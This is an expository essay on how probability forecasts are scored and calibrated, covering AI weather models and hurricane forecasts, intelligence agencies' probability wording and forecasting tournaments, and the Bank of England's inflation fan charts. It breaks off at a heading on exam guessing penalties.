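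The improvement in WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts depends heavily on which rain measurements they are scored against. Across all of 2024, at short lead times, its CRPS was up to 60% better than earlier models' against a satellite product, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Rasp and colleagues point out that the satellite product was also one of the model's training targets, so it isn't an independent check. Few companies advertise a consumer product by its result on a proper score such as CRPS, but Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) gave all three figures in a launch post aimed largely at ordinary users of its search and maps.

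Training on a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration on new weather. A model learns how much spread its ensemble needs from its errors on the training data, which are smaller than its errors on new weather. WeatherNext 3 is larger than its predecessor, which widens that gap. To compensate, its developers switch off random parts of the network when it makes real forecasts, with different parts off for each ensemble member. WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities were better calibrated than those of ENS and the previous DeepMind model, but its ensembles for the strength and size of tropical cyclones were more overconfident than its predecessor's.

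### The 2026 hurricane season

Hurricanes are the most public test of these models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the company increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000, which matters for rare dangers such as a storm that suddenly strengthens. An event with a 1% chance will be missing from a 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, but will appear in about ten members of a 1,000-member ensemble.

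AI models beat the NHC's official track forecasts at nearly every range in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A later article from the same Miami television station, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), gives results up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's five-day track forecasts had up to 30% less error than the NHC's. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, where a blend of several models that corrects for their biases did best. The sample leans toward the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes below-normal activity in the Atlantic, and Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the first Atlantic hurricane formed only in October.

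These comparisons use the average error of a single predicted track, so they do not test whether the probabilities were right. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) presents a probability-based comparison for that first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, which struck near Destin, Florida. The company HurriLab scored the ensembles using the energy score, an extension of the CRPS to positions on a map. DeepMind's ensembles did best, the European and US AI ensembles came next, and both physics-based ensembles were far behind. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late. This is one storm, and it drew attention because it hit a populated coast, so the comparison can't establish how well calibrated any of the ensembles are.

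ECMWF's AI model has been much worse at forecasting storm strength, and Local 10 called its forecasts worse than climatology. The station warned that the AI ensemble underestimated storms too, despite its different training, so the training data are a likelier common cause than blurring. Global weather archives tend to smooth out the intense core of a hurricane. In addition to such archives, DeepMind trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error of its single AI forecast to a third in tests on 2025 storms, though it did not yet cover the ensemble.

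Human forecasters also try to keep their forecasts stable from one update to the next, which these scores don't measure. The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this stability because officials may have to order evacuations based on its forecasts. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecast track had much less error than the NHC's but swung back and forth, while the NHC moved its track steadily east. Some of this caution is sound forecasting, since a sudden shift in a model may be noise, but forecasters who hold back a change they already believe in are hedging.

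### ECMWF's forecasting competition

Since August 2025 ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a public competition to predict temperature, pressure and rain around the world three and four weeks ahead. At that range even good forecasts are only slightly better than climatology. Each week, teams state the probability that the weather at each place will fall into each fifth of its historical range. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the ranking uses Epstein's ranked probability score, converted into skill against a constant forecast of 20% for every fifth. If the temperature falls in the second-warmest fifth, some possible forecasts score as follows:

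| Probabilities, coldest to warmest fifth | Score (lower is better) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.60 | 0% |
| 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 25% | 0.34 | +44% |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.00 | −67% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 3.00 | −400% |

The score penalises false certainty, but less when the forecast is close.

Several of the rules prevent problems that older verification schemes had. The boundaries between the fifths come from the previous twenty years, so the baseline doesn't depend on the weather under test. For the 13-week rankings, ECMWF adds up the errors before calculating skill, which avoids the averages of percentages that made Diemer's results for dry stations erratic. A team must enter the same model every week to appear in those rankings, so it can't skip difficult weeks. The evaluation code is public. The weekly rankings are less sound, because a team that only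 wants to come first among dozens in one week may do better by exaggerating its probabilities and hoping to get lucky.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both ranges from September to November 2025, and seven did in the following three months. MicroDuet, the consistent leader, uses AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, a method that descends from the model output statistics of 1968. It significantly outperformed those forecasts on every variable. The best purely data-driven model showed little significant improvement over ECMWF's forecasts except on rain.

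Talib and colleagues thought the rising scores suggested that teams were improving their models. A later analysis in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) found that most of the increase in skilful models came from new entries, while the number of skilful established models stayed fairly stable. Teams said that calibrating their probabilities to the scoring system was one of their main difficulties.

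### Why developers accepted these scores

AI weather models moved to probabilities partly because their established rival, ENS, already produced them. ENS had been running for thirty years and ECMWF already published its CRPS, so anyone who claimed to have the world's best forecast had to compete on that score. A low squared error was less convincing, because meteorologists knew that blurring could produce it. Good data alone doesn't explain the change. Weather forecasters learn the outcome within days, everywhere on Earth, and share archives going back decades, but the developers of the first AI weather models had the same data and still trained on squared error.

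The CRPS was also convenient for engineers because they could use it both to train a model and to rank it, an approach that developers of language models have since tried with other proper scores. Engineers also had little to lose by adopting it. Complaints about bad forecasts go to the forecast office or the broadcaster, so the people who train the models have less reason to shade a probability than the forecasters whom Murphy and Winkler surveyed in 1972.

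## Intelligence agencies, which standardised words before scores

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, known as a National Intelligence Estimate, of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

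### Kent's scale

Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the intelligence agencies' classified journal. He and another board member, Max Foster, had responded by drawing up a chart. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds and settled on five steps, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were never to attach an adjective to it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

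Some officials pasted the chart on their walls and others laughed at it. Kent's firmest opponents, whom he called the "poets", believed that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood. They argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this. Foster soon left, and Kent stopped seeking an agreed vocabulary. Rank was another obstacle. The agencies' chiefs made the final revisions, and no drafter could tell the director of the CIA that a phrase just written broke the rules.

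Kent also suspected that the writers had a motive to be vague, which no chart could remove. A phrase like "serious possibility" seemed to have a definite meaning but relieved them of responsibility for whatever happened.

A survey published alongside Kent's essay gave each side some support. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers what such expressions meant. They largely agreed on "probable" and its equivalents, but not on "possible" or many verb forms.

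### Percentages without scores

Daniel Graham, a general who had worked under Kent, later prompted the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to print Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 the agency went further and tried percentages. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to Graham and another general, Samuel Wilson, who thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

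In selected reports, analysts gave each judgement a percentage and added a letter for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then asked 750 readers for their opinions. Only 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters. From July the agency put percentages on every major judgement in one series of reports. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably, in some form, for another two years.

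Marchio found no document that explains why it ended. Its sponsors had left, and a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for numbers. Some analysts objected that a percentage could make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, also blamed poor training and inconsistent tracking of whether judgements had been accurate.

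That failure set the DIA apart from the weather forecasters it was imitating. A forecaster in Philadelphia in 1965 could look up how often rain had followed a forecast of 70%, but a DIA analyst who wrote 70% had no such record to show a colleague who called the figure a hunch.

### The official vocabularies

Congress took an interest in how intelligence agencies expressed uncertainty after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law required evaluations of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and a 2007 directive turned this into standards for analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, drafted rules for expressing probability in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them. In 2015, 51 years after Kent's essay, ODNI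 assigned numbers to probability words in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*.

The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government describes in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table compares both with Kent's chart.

| Kent, 1964 | US directive, 2015 | UK yardstick, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
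| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% |

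Kent's chart had no word for a 15% chance. The newer scales fill that gap but differ from each other. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. The British phrase sounds much more alarming and breaks Kent's rule about adjectives. Defence Intelligence, a British military agency, has used it in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

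The British government says it chose its terms to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Dhami (2018) found that analysts do not always stick to such terms. Their wording varied widely, and they left out some of the standard phrases and sometimes used others with a different meaning from the official one. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, describe a similar problem with the standard grades for the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information. When the two grades conflicted, analysts disagreed sharply about how likely the information was to be true.

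In one attempt to score American intelligence reports, readers had to turn the reports' words into the probabilities they seemed to imply. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb, 2022), a research consultancy's review, describes a criticism of this method by David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist. The reports' average Brier score was two and a half times as high with the worst reader's probabilities as with the best reader's. Across the five readers, these scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores for the readers' own forecasts. The exercise may therefore have measured the readers' skill more than the analysts'.

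### Scoring Canadian forecasts

One Canadian unit avoided this problem by recording numbers privately. Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where analysts chose from a fixed list of terms and noted the equivalent probability, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". As Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options, the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. Recording them helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean and made it possible to check the forecasts later.

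*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared forecasts with outcomes, using intelligence reports that 15 analysts wrote from March 2005 to December 2011. Two experts from outside the analysts' division coded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded. The main results cover 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes.

The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Murphy's decomposition splits this score into 0.016 of miscalibration, minus 0.182 of resolution, plus 0.240 of uncertainty. The forecasts' skill against a constant forecast was therefore 69%, compared with 53% for Philadelphia's best rain forecasts.

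That baseline was probably too easy to beat. One of the forecasts was that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war in the next six months, which anyone could have made by assuming no change. Mandel and Barnes did not score a forecaster who always predicted no change, so we can't tell how much of the 69% reflects expertise. But the analysts also did well on the forecasts that experts rated as harder. They scored 0.913 on these and 0.966 on the easier ones, on a measure of resolution where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1.

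Their main fault was *underconfidence*, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%. The best simple correction changed 75% to 90%, 25% to 10%, and 90% to 100%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. Raising 90% to 100% is also risky, since a single miss would bring an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

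The analysts were more underconfident about harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution, since analysts must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials and know the consequences of getting important ones wrong. Mandel and Tetlock add that training warns analysts about overconfidence but almost never about underconfidence. Without scores, neither the analysts nor their trainers could have known which problem the analysts had.

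### The forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran public forecasting tournaments. Five university-based groups competed to give the best probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, and 199 questions, of the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project.

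The project paid its volunteers a flat $150 or $250 a year for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters gained only status, through leaderboards that showed the best Brier scores. Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. After the first year, it put the top 2%, 60 people it called *superforecasters*, into five teams of their own.

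The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs. A forecaster who gave 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.250.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
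| In teams, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who said 50% every time. Training and working in teams each improved calibration and resolution, but teams helped more.

The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the project chose them for their record and then gave them better teammates. They made 7.8 predictions per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, so effort must account for some of it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that superforecasters did not in either of two years. *The Psychology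 of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) likewise found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time among 743 participants.

Unlike the Canadian analysts, the volunteers were overconfident. When they assigned an answer a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, it was right only about 70% of the time. Many failed to revise their forecasts.

One question from the first year shows why scores need many cases. It asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone. An inquiry into that one surprise would have favoured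 the weaker forecasters, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The public evidence is weak for the famous claim that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported the figure in November 2013.

The closest thing to a test compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts on 139 questions from 2013–14 with those of the agencies' internal *prediction market*, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events and the prices served as probabilities. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, but they concede that nobody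 has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts' market.

The winning method combined ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, but several other methods came within 2% of it. Arb points out that when the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and that a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from how the project combined the forecasts.

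The analysts in the market were also unusual. Mandel's commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), notes that they had volunteered, probably liked making forecasts, and got clear feedback, which analysts writing ordinary reports rarely get. Someone who replied to Arb's review added that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. The results suggest that secret information gave no large advantage on these questions, but they don't show that amateurs are better than experts working in their own fields.

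### Why routine scoring did not follow

By 2015 the agencies had evidence that analysts' forecasts could be scored and that practice with scores was associated with good calibration. Yet Mandel and Irwin (2021) reported in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still did not track their accuracy.

Some of the reasons are practical. Even in Barnes's division, which had prepared for scoring, only 39% of the 3,881 judgements ended up in the main results. A quarter explained past or present events, and another 15% were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Of the remaining forecasts, 16% used words like "might" that were too vague to convert into a number. About a fifth of those with numbers had unclear outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough. Including these unclear cases as partial outcomes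 raised the average Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

Feedback is also slow and scarce. The 1,514 Canadian forecasts amount to about 100 per analyst over nearly seven years, spread across nine possible probabilities. Philadelphia's weather station made almost as many forecasts in total for a single time range in two years. An agency can therefore assess a whole division's calibration long before it can tell much about one analyst's.

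A forecast can also change the outcome. The Soviet bloc did not invade Yugoslavia in 1951, so a board member who put the chance of an invasion at 20% would have scored 0.04, and one who put it at 80% would have scored 0.64. But if the warning had led Western governments to take steps that deterred an attack, 80% might have been the right estimate of the chance of an invasion without those steps. Analysts can avoid this problem by forecasting what will happen if policy stays the same, but nobody can score that forecast if policy changes.

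Blame also discourages agencies from scoring their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes describe a pattern in which critics punish agencies for their most recent error, so agencies become too quick to warn after a missed threat and too slow after a false alarm. A long record of scores would help them resist these swings, but it would also give critics a number to quote. Mandel and Barnes think some agencies fear what the record would reveal.

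Customers have differed in whether they wanted to hear about uncertainty. Kent complained that officials would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" as an answer. They would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to take the question to people who knew less. In the 1970s, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Ellsworth and his staff pressed the agencies to quantify their uncertainty, and the DIA's experiment owed much to them. But this demand came from a few people in temporary jobs, and it faded when they left.

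### Would scoring distort analysis?

The most common objection to numbers is still that they look too precise. The British government says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Philadelphia's early rain forecasts didn't rest on a formula either, but they were well calibrated. The Canadian system deals with the objection more directly by not showing readers the numbers, so they can't take them too literally.

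Scoring could also tempt analysts to write about near-certainties, which get better Brier scores than open questions do. The US directive already tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce their risk of being wrong. In the tournament, Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by comparing people only with others who had answered the same question. This is harder in an agency, where often only one specialist covers a country. Managers could set the questions themselves, or use the scores to correct and train a whole division without ranking its members.

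Another worry is that analysts would neglect explanation, which nobody can score this way. Mandel distinguishes *process accountability*, which means judging analysts by whether they followed good methods, from *outcome accountability*, which means judging them by whether they turned out to be right. He does not propose using outcomes alone, and he leaves the balance to policymakers.

One weakness of process accountability is that the approved methods may not work. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who developed a popular technique for comparing hypotheses, doubted that it needed experimental testing and was content to rely on common sense. Mandel and Tetlock cite an experiment in which analysts trained to use the technique gave less coherent probabilities than analysts who used their own methods. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale that American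 reviewers use to grade reports is reliable or valid.

The official rules still emphasise process over outcomes. The US directive requires every agency to review its reports against the analytic standards, and a later amendment added annual training in them. One standard calls for accurate judgements, and the directive notes that clear wording "permits assessment for accuracy" once the facts are known. The British guidance of March 2025 adds ratings of high, moderate or low confidence, which describe how sound the basis for a judgement is. Neither document requires anyone to record what happened afterwards.

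## The Bank of England's fan charts and their withdrawal

The Bank of England, unlike the intelligence agencies, published its probabilities as numbers for more than 25 years and sometimes checked them against outcomes. From February 1996 it presented its inflation forecasts as a *fan chart*, which shades possible inflation rates over the next two years by how likely they are. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the charts, and the Bank has since turned to scenarios.

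### How the committee drew the fan

From 1993 the Bank had used a simpler chart, with a single line for expected inflation and a shaded area extending one average forecast error above and below it. Britton, Fisher and Whitley, in *The Inflation Report projections*, explain that readers concentrated on the line. Readers also often mistook the edges of the shading for upper and lower limits, although the Bank expected inflation to fall outside them almost half the time.

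The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which has set UK interest rates since 1997, chose the central path, width and skew of each fan chart. The central path was the most likely course of inflation. The width started from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and members could adjust it. In February 2003, for example, they widened the fan because of the threat of war with Iraq. They used the skew to make one side of the fan wider than the other when they thought the risks were unbalanced.

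Bank staff set the skew by running a model under an alternative assumption and multiplying the effect on inflation by the probability that the MPC gave that assumption. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and paid windfalls to their members. The Bank expected people to spend little of this money in the first year, but thought spending was more likely to exceed that forecast than to fall short of it. If the MPC had given a 40% probability to a spending spree that added one percentage point to inflation, the average forecast would have been 0.4 points above the most likely one. Staff then joined halves of two bell curves of different widths to make a curve with the required gap between the average and the most likely value.

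In the August 1997 chart, the darkest band at each date had a 10% chance of containing inflation. Each of the eight pairs of progressively lighter bands around it added another 10%, so the whole fan covered 90%, leaving a 10% chance that inflation would fall outside it. The table applies these rules to an invented forecast in which the most likely inflation rate is 2.5%, the target at the time. The half-curve above that rate has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, compared with 0.5 points for the half-curve below.

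| Part of the fan | Chance of containing inflation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest band | 10% | 2.44% to 2.63% |
| Central three shades | 30% | 2.31% to 2.89% |
| Central five shades | 50% | 2.16% to 3.17% |
| Whole fan | 90% | 1.68% to 4.14% |

In this example, inflation has a two-thirds chance of exceeding its most likely value, and the average forecast is 2.9%. Someone who looked only at the central path would think inflation was on target.

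### Where the outcomes fell

The usual test of such forecasts is to find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. In the example, inflation of 3.17% would be at the 67th percentile. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many forecasts. Too many outcomes near the middle mean the fans were too wide, and too many at the ends mean they were too narrow. The test measures calibration but not resolution.

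Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, applied the test to the MPC's first 22 one-year-ahead inflation forecasts. The mean error was only 0.01 percentage points, but 15 of the 22 outcomes fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles, compared with an expected 11. Wallis concluded that the charts had "fanned out too much".

The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC’s fan charts* reported similar results in 2005, with a larger excess at two years.

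| Forecast | Outcomes | In central 30% of fan | In central 50% of fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 11 (46%) | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 8 (36%) | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 8 (32%) | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) |

If the 22 two-year inflation outcomes had been independent, a calibrated forecaster would have had about one chance in 460 of seeing 18 or more in the central half. But they were far from independent, because the Bank made these forecasts between February 1998 and May 2003, which contains fewer than three separate two-year periods. One long calm spell could therefore account for much of the result. The Bank's researchers tried to allow for this overlap and still found evidence against the longest-range inflation forecasts, but warned that their adjustment was approximate.

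By contrast, the growth fans were too narrow at short range. Twelve outcomes for the current quarter were above the 98th percentile, where a calibrated forecaster would expect only one outcome in fifty. This happened mainly because statisticians later revised the official growth figures, and the Bank widened its short-range growth fans in response.

Galbraith and van Norden (2009), in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, also measured resolution, which is how well forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases. They turned each fan into the probability of a single event, such as inflation staying at or below its target, and applied Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. The inflation forecasts had resolution up to about a year ahead, but the growth forecasts had little beyond one quarter.

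Their data stopped just before the worst of the financial crisis. The Bank acknowledged in August 2009 that its charts from early 2008 had assigned little probability to what followed. The MPC then repeatedly predicted too much growth and too little inflation, according to an outside review by David Stockton quoted in the Bank of England's 2013 speech *Forecast errors*.

In the next, larger shock, inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts from mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). A symmetrical fan would have had to be more than 16 points wide to include that outcome. The typical error of one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25.

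Over 2015–25, outside forecasters' typical inflation errors were equal to the Bank's or up to 10% larger, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts held up against common benchmarks. The 2026 evaluation attributes about half of the peak error to later rises in energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. This excuses the central path more than the fan, which was supposed to allow for unforeseen shocks. But the evaluation scores only the central projections, so it doesn't show how badly calibrated the fans were.

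### Bernanke's case against the charts

The Bank's governing body commissioned a review of the Bank's forecasting in May 2023 and announced in July that Bernanke would lead it. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that the Bank's recent errors were similar to those of other central banks. Bernanke objected mainly to how the MPC made the fan charts. He thought past errors were a defensible starting point, but that members then changed the width and skew with little or no explicit basis in data, which gave "a false sense of precision". In November 2022, for example, Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden described a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation (quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*).

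The MPC also adjusted each chart without systematically working out the implications for the others, although a shock to inflation usually affects growth and unemployment too. Consistent charts would require hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks. Weather centres run similar ensembles, but Bernanke considered such simulations impractical for the Bank and noted that the results would be invalid if the pattern of shocks was unstable.

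The charts had also attracted little attention. The media rarely showed them, and most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought they communicated little. He recommended replacing them with the Bank's record of past errors, a written description of the risks, and *scenarios*, which show what would happen under different assumptions, such as a jump in energy prices. He also wanted the Bank to stop publishing the average forecast, because it depended on the skew.

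Bernanke relied on observation and interviews for his view that the MPC's adjustments added little information beyond past forecast errors. The Bank published the parameters of every fan, so a researcher could test this view by comparing the published fans with fans built from past errors alone, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather centres use to score whole distributions. The early forecasts would be unlikely to give a clear answer, since their average skew was only 0.075 percentage points and the standard deviation of the errors was 0.42.

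### Economists who wanted to keep the probabilities

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from economists who follow the Bank. Aikman raised the problem of accountability. Over a long period, anyone could check how often inflation had fallen within each band of the fan chart, but he couldn't see how to check scenarios in a similar way.

Richard Barwell argued that the MPC needs the average of all possible outcomes to set interest rates, and that a few scenarios can't provide it. Under Bernanke's proposal, the public might learn that the risks to inflation were upward but not by how much. In the example above, people could not then tell 2.5% from 2.9%. Barwell accepted that the width and skew were very hard to estimate, but he wanted the Bank to try harder, because having to produce the numbers made members think about what mattered.

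Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, thought the choice of scenarios would be even more arbitrary than the fan. He blamed the public and the media for ignoring the charts, and expected them to ignore scenarios too if there was still a central forecast to quote. But he pointed out that the Bank itself had neglected the charts. When Mark Carney was governor, it kept the two-year inflation fan at a constant width with no skew.

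Kate Barker, another former member, agreed with Bernanke that the existing charts were probably no longer useful. She thought very wide fans could make less informed readers think the Bank did not know what it was doing, but that a better-designed fan could still show, more easily than scenarios could, how a known shock might play out.

The Bank could also have combined the two approaches. Michael Grady of Aviva Investors suggested that Bank staff give the MPC a probability for each scenario. To score those probabilities, someone would first have to define which outcomes count as each scenario, because the economy will almost never follow a published path exactly.

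### What the Bank publishes now

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) presents the new approach as a response to a less stable economic environment. The spreadsheets accompanying the November 2025 *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2025) cover a central projection and scenarios. The Bank published scenarios again in April 2026, when the war in Iran threatened to raise inflation (Peel Hunt, *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report*, 2026). Former MPC members defended the approach as suited to such uncertain times (Central Banking, *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*).

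The central projection no longer represents the MPC's "best collective judgement"; a majority of members need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline. Yet in its 2026 evaluation, the Bank tests its central projections for accuracy, bias and efficient use of information, using the data available when it made each forecast. The Bank has published the code and data, and plans further evaluations.

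### How inflation differs from rain

Rain forecasters can collect over a thousand outcomes in two years, but the MPC publishes only four sets of forecasts a year, and most of the shocks that affect one set also affect the next. Waiting for more data only partly solves this, because the economy changes in the meantime. The inflation fan narrowed by almost half between 1998 and 2005 as calm years replaced turbulent ones in the ten-year record of forecast errors. Wallis thought the Bank was still looking too far back. Using only recent errors would have improved the calibration he measured, but it would also have made the 2008 crisis look even less likely.

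The MPC also influences what it forecasts. If inflation looks likely to miss the target, members can change interest rates, so a two-year outcome near the centre of the fan may reflect successful policy as well as a fan that was too wide. Wallis concentrated on one-year forecasts because interest rates have less time to affect the outcome. An intelligence agency's warning can also change the events it predicts, but influencing inflation is part of the MPC's job.

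The charts also did not always express what the MPC believed, because its rules required it to base forecasts on market expectations of interest rates and on announced government policy. In February 2021 it projected high unemployment on the assumption that the government's pandemic wage subsidies would end, although people widely expected the government to extend them. A proper scoring rule, by contrast, rewards forecasters for reporting their own beliefs.

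Each fan was also a compromise within a committee, so its score could not show which members had judged well. Stockton suggested in 2012 that members vote on the forecast, but the Bank did not adopt the idea. Barwell wanted each member to publish a separate outlook under their own name. Barker, a member from 2001 to 2010, recalled a bias in the group's decisions, in that it never seemed appropriate to say that they were *less* uncertain than usual.

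Members had little to lose from this caution. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to the 2026 evaluation that the MPC should be judged by whether it sets good policy to meet the inflation target, and that forecasts are a means to that end. This is reasonable for a body that controls interest rates, but it gives members no personal stake in whether a fan is well calibrated. An outcome outside the fan is embarrassing, but few people notice when a fan is too wide. Publishing a score might not have done much to change this, because if forecast errors follow a bell curve, doubling the correct width of the fan makes the expected CRPS only 16% worse.

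## Examinations that penalise wrong answers

Exams avoid many of the problems that made inflation forecasts and intelligence judgements hard to score. The examiner knows the answers in advance, can ask hundreds of questions at one sitting, and need not worry that the candidates will change the outcome. AI benchmarks are more like exams than weather forecasts, since they typically give every model the same questions, with known answers, and rank the models by total score. Examiners have worried about guessing ever since multiple-choice tests became common, and have tried several ways of penalising it.

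### Correction for guessing

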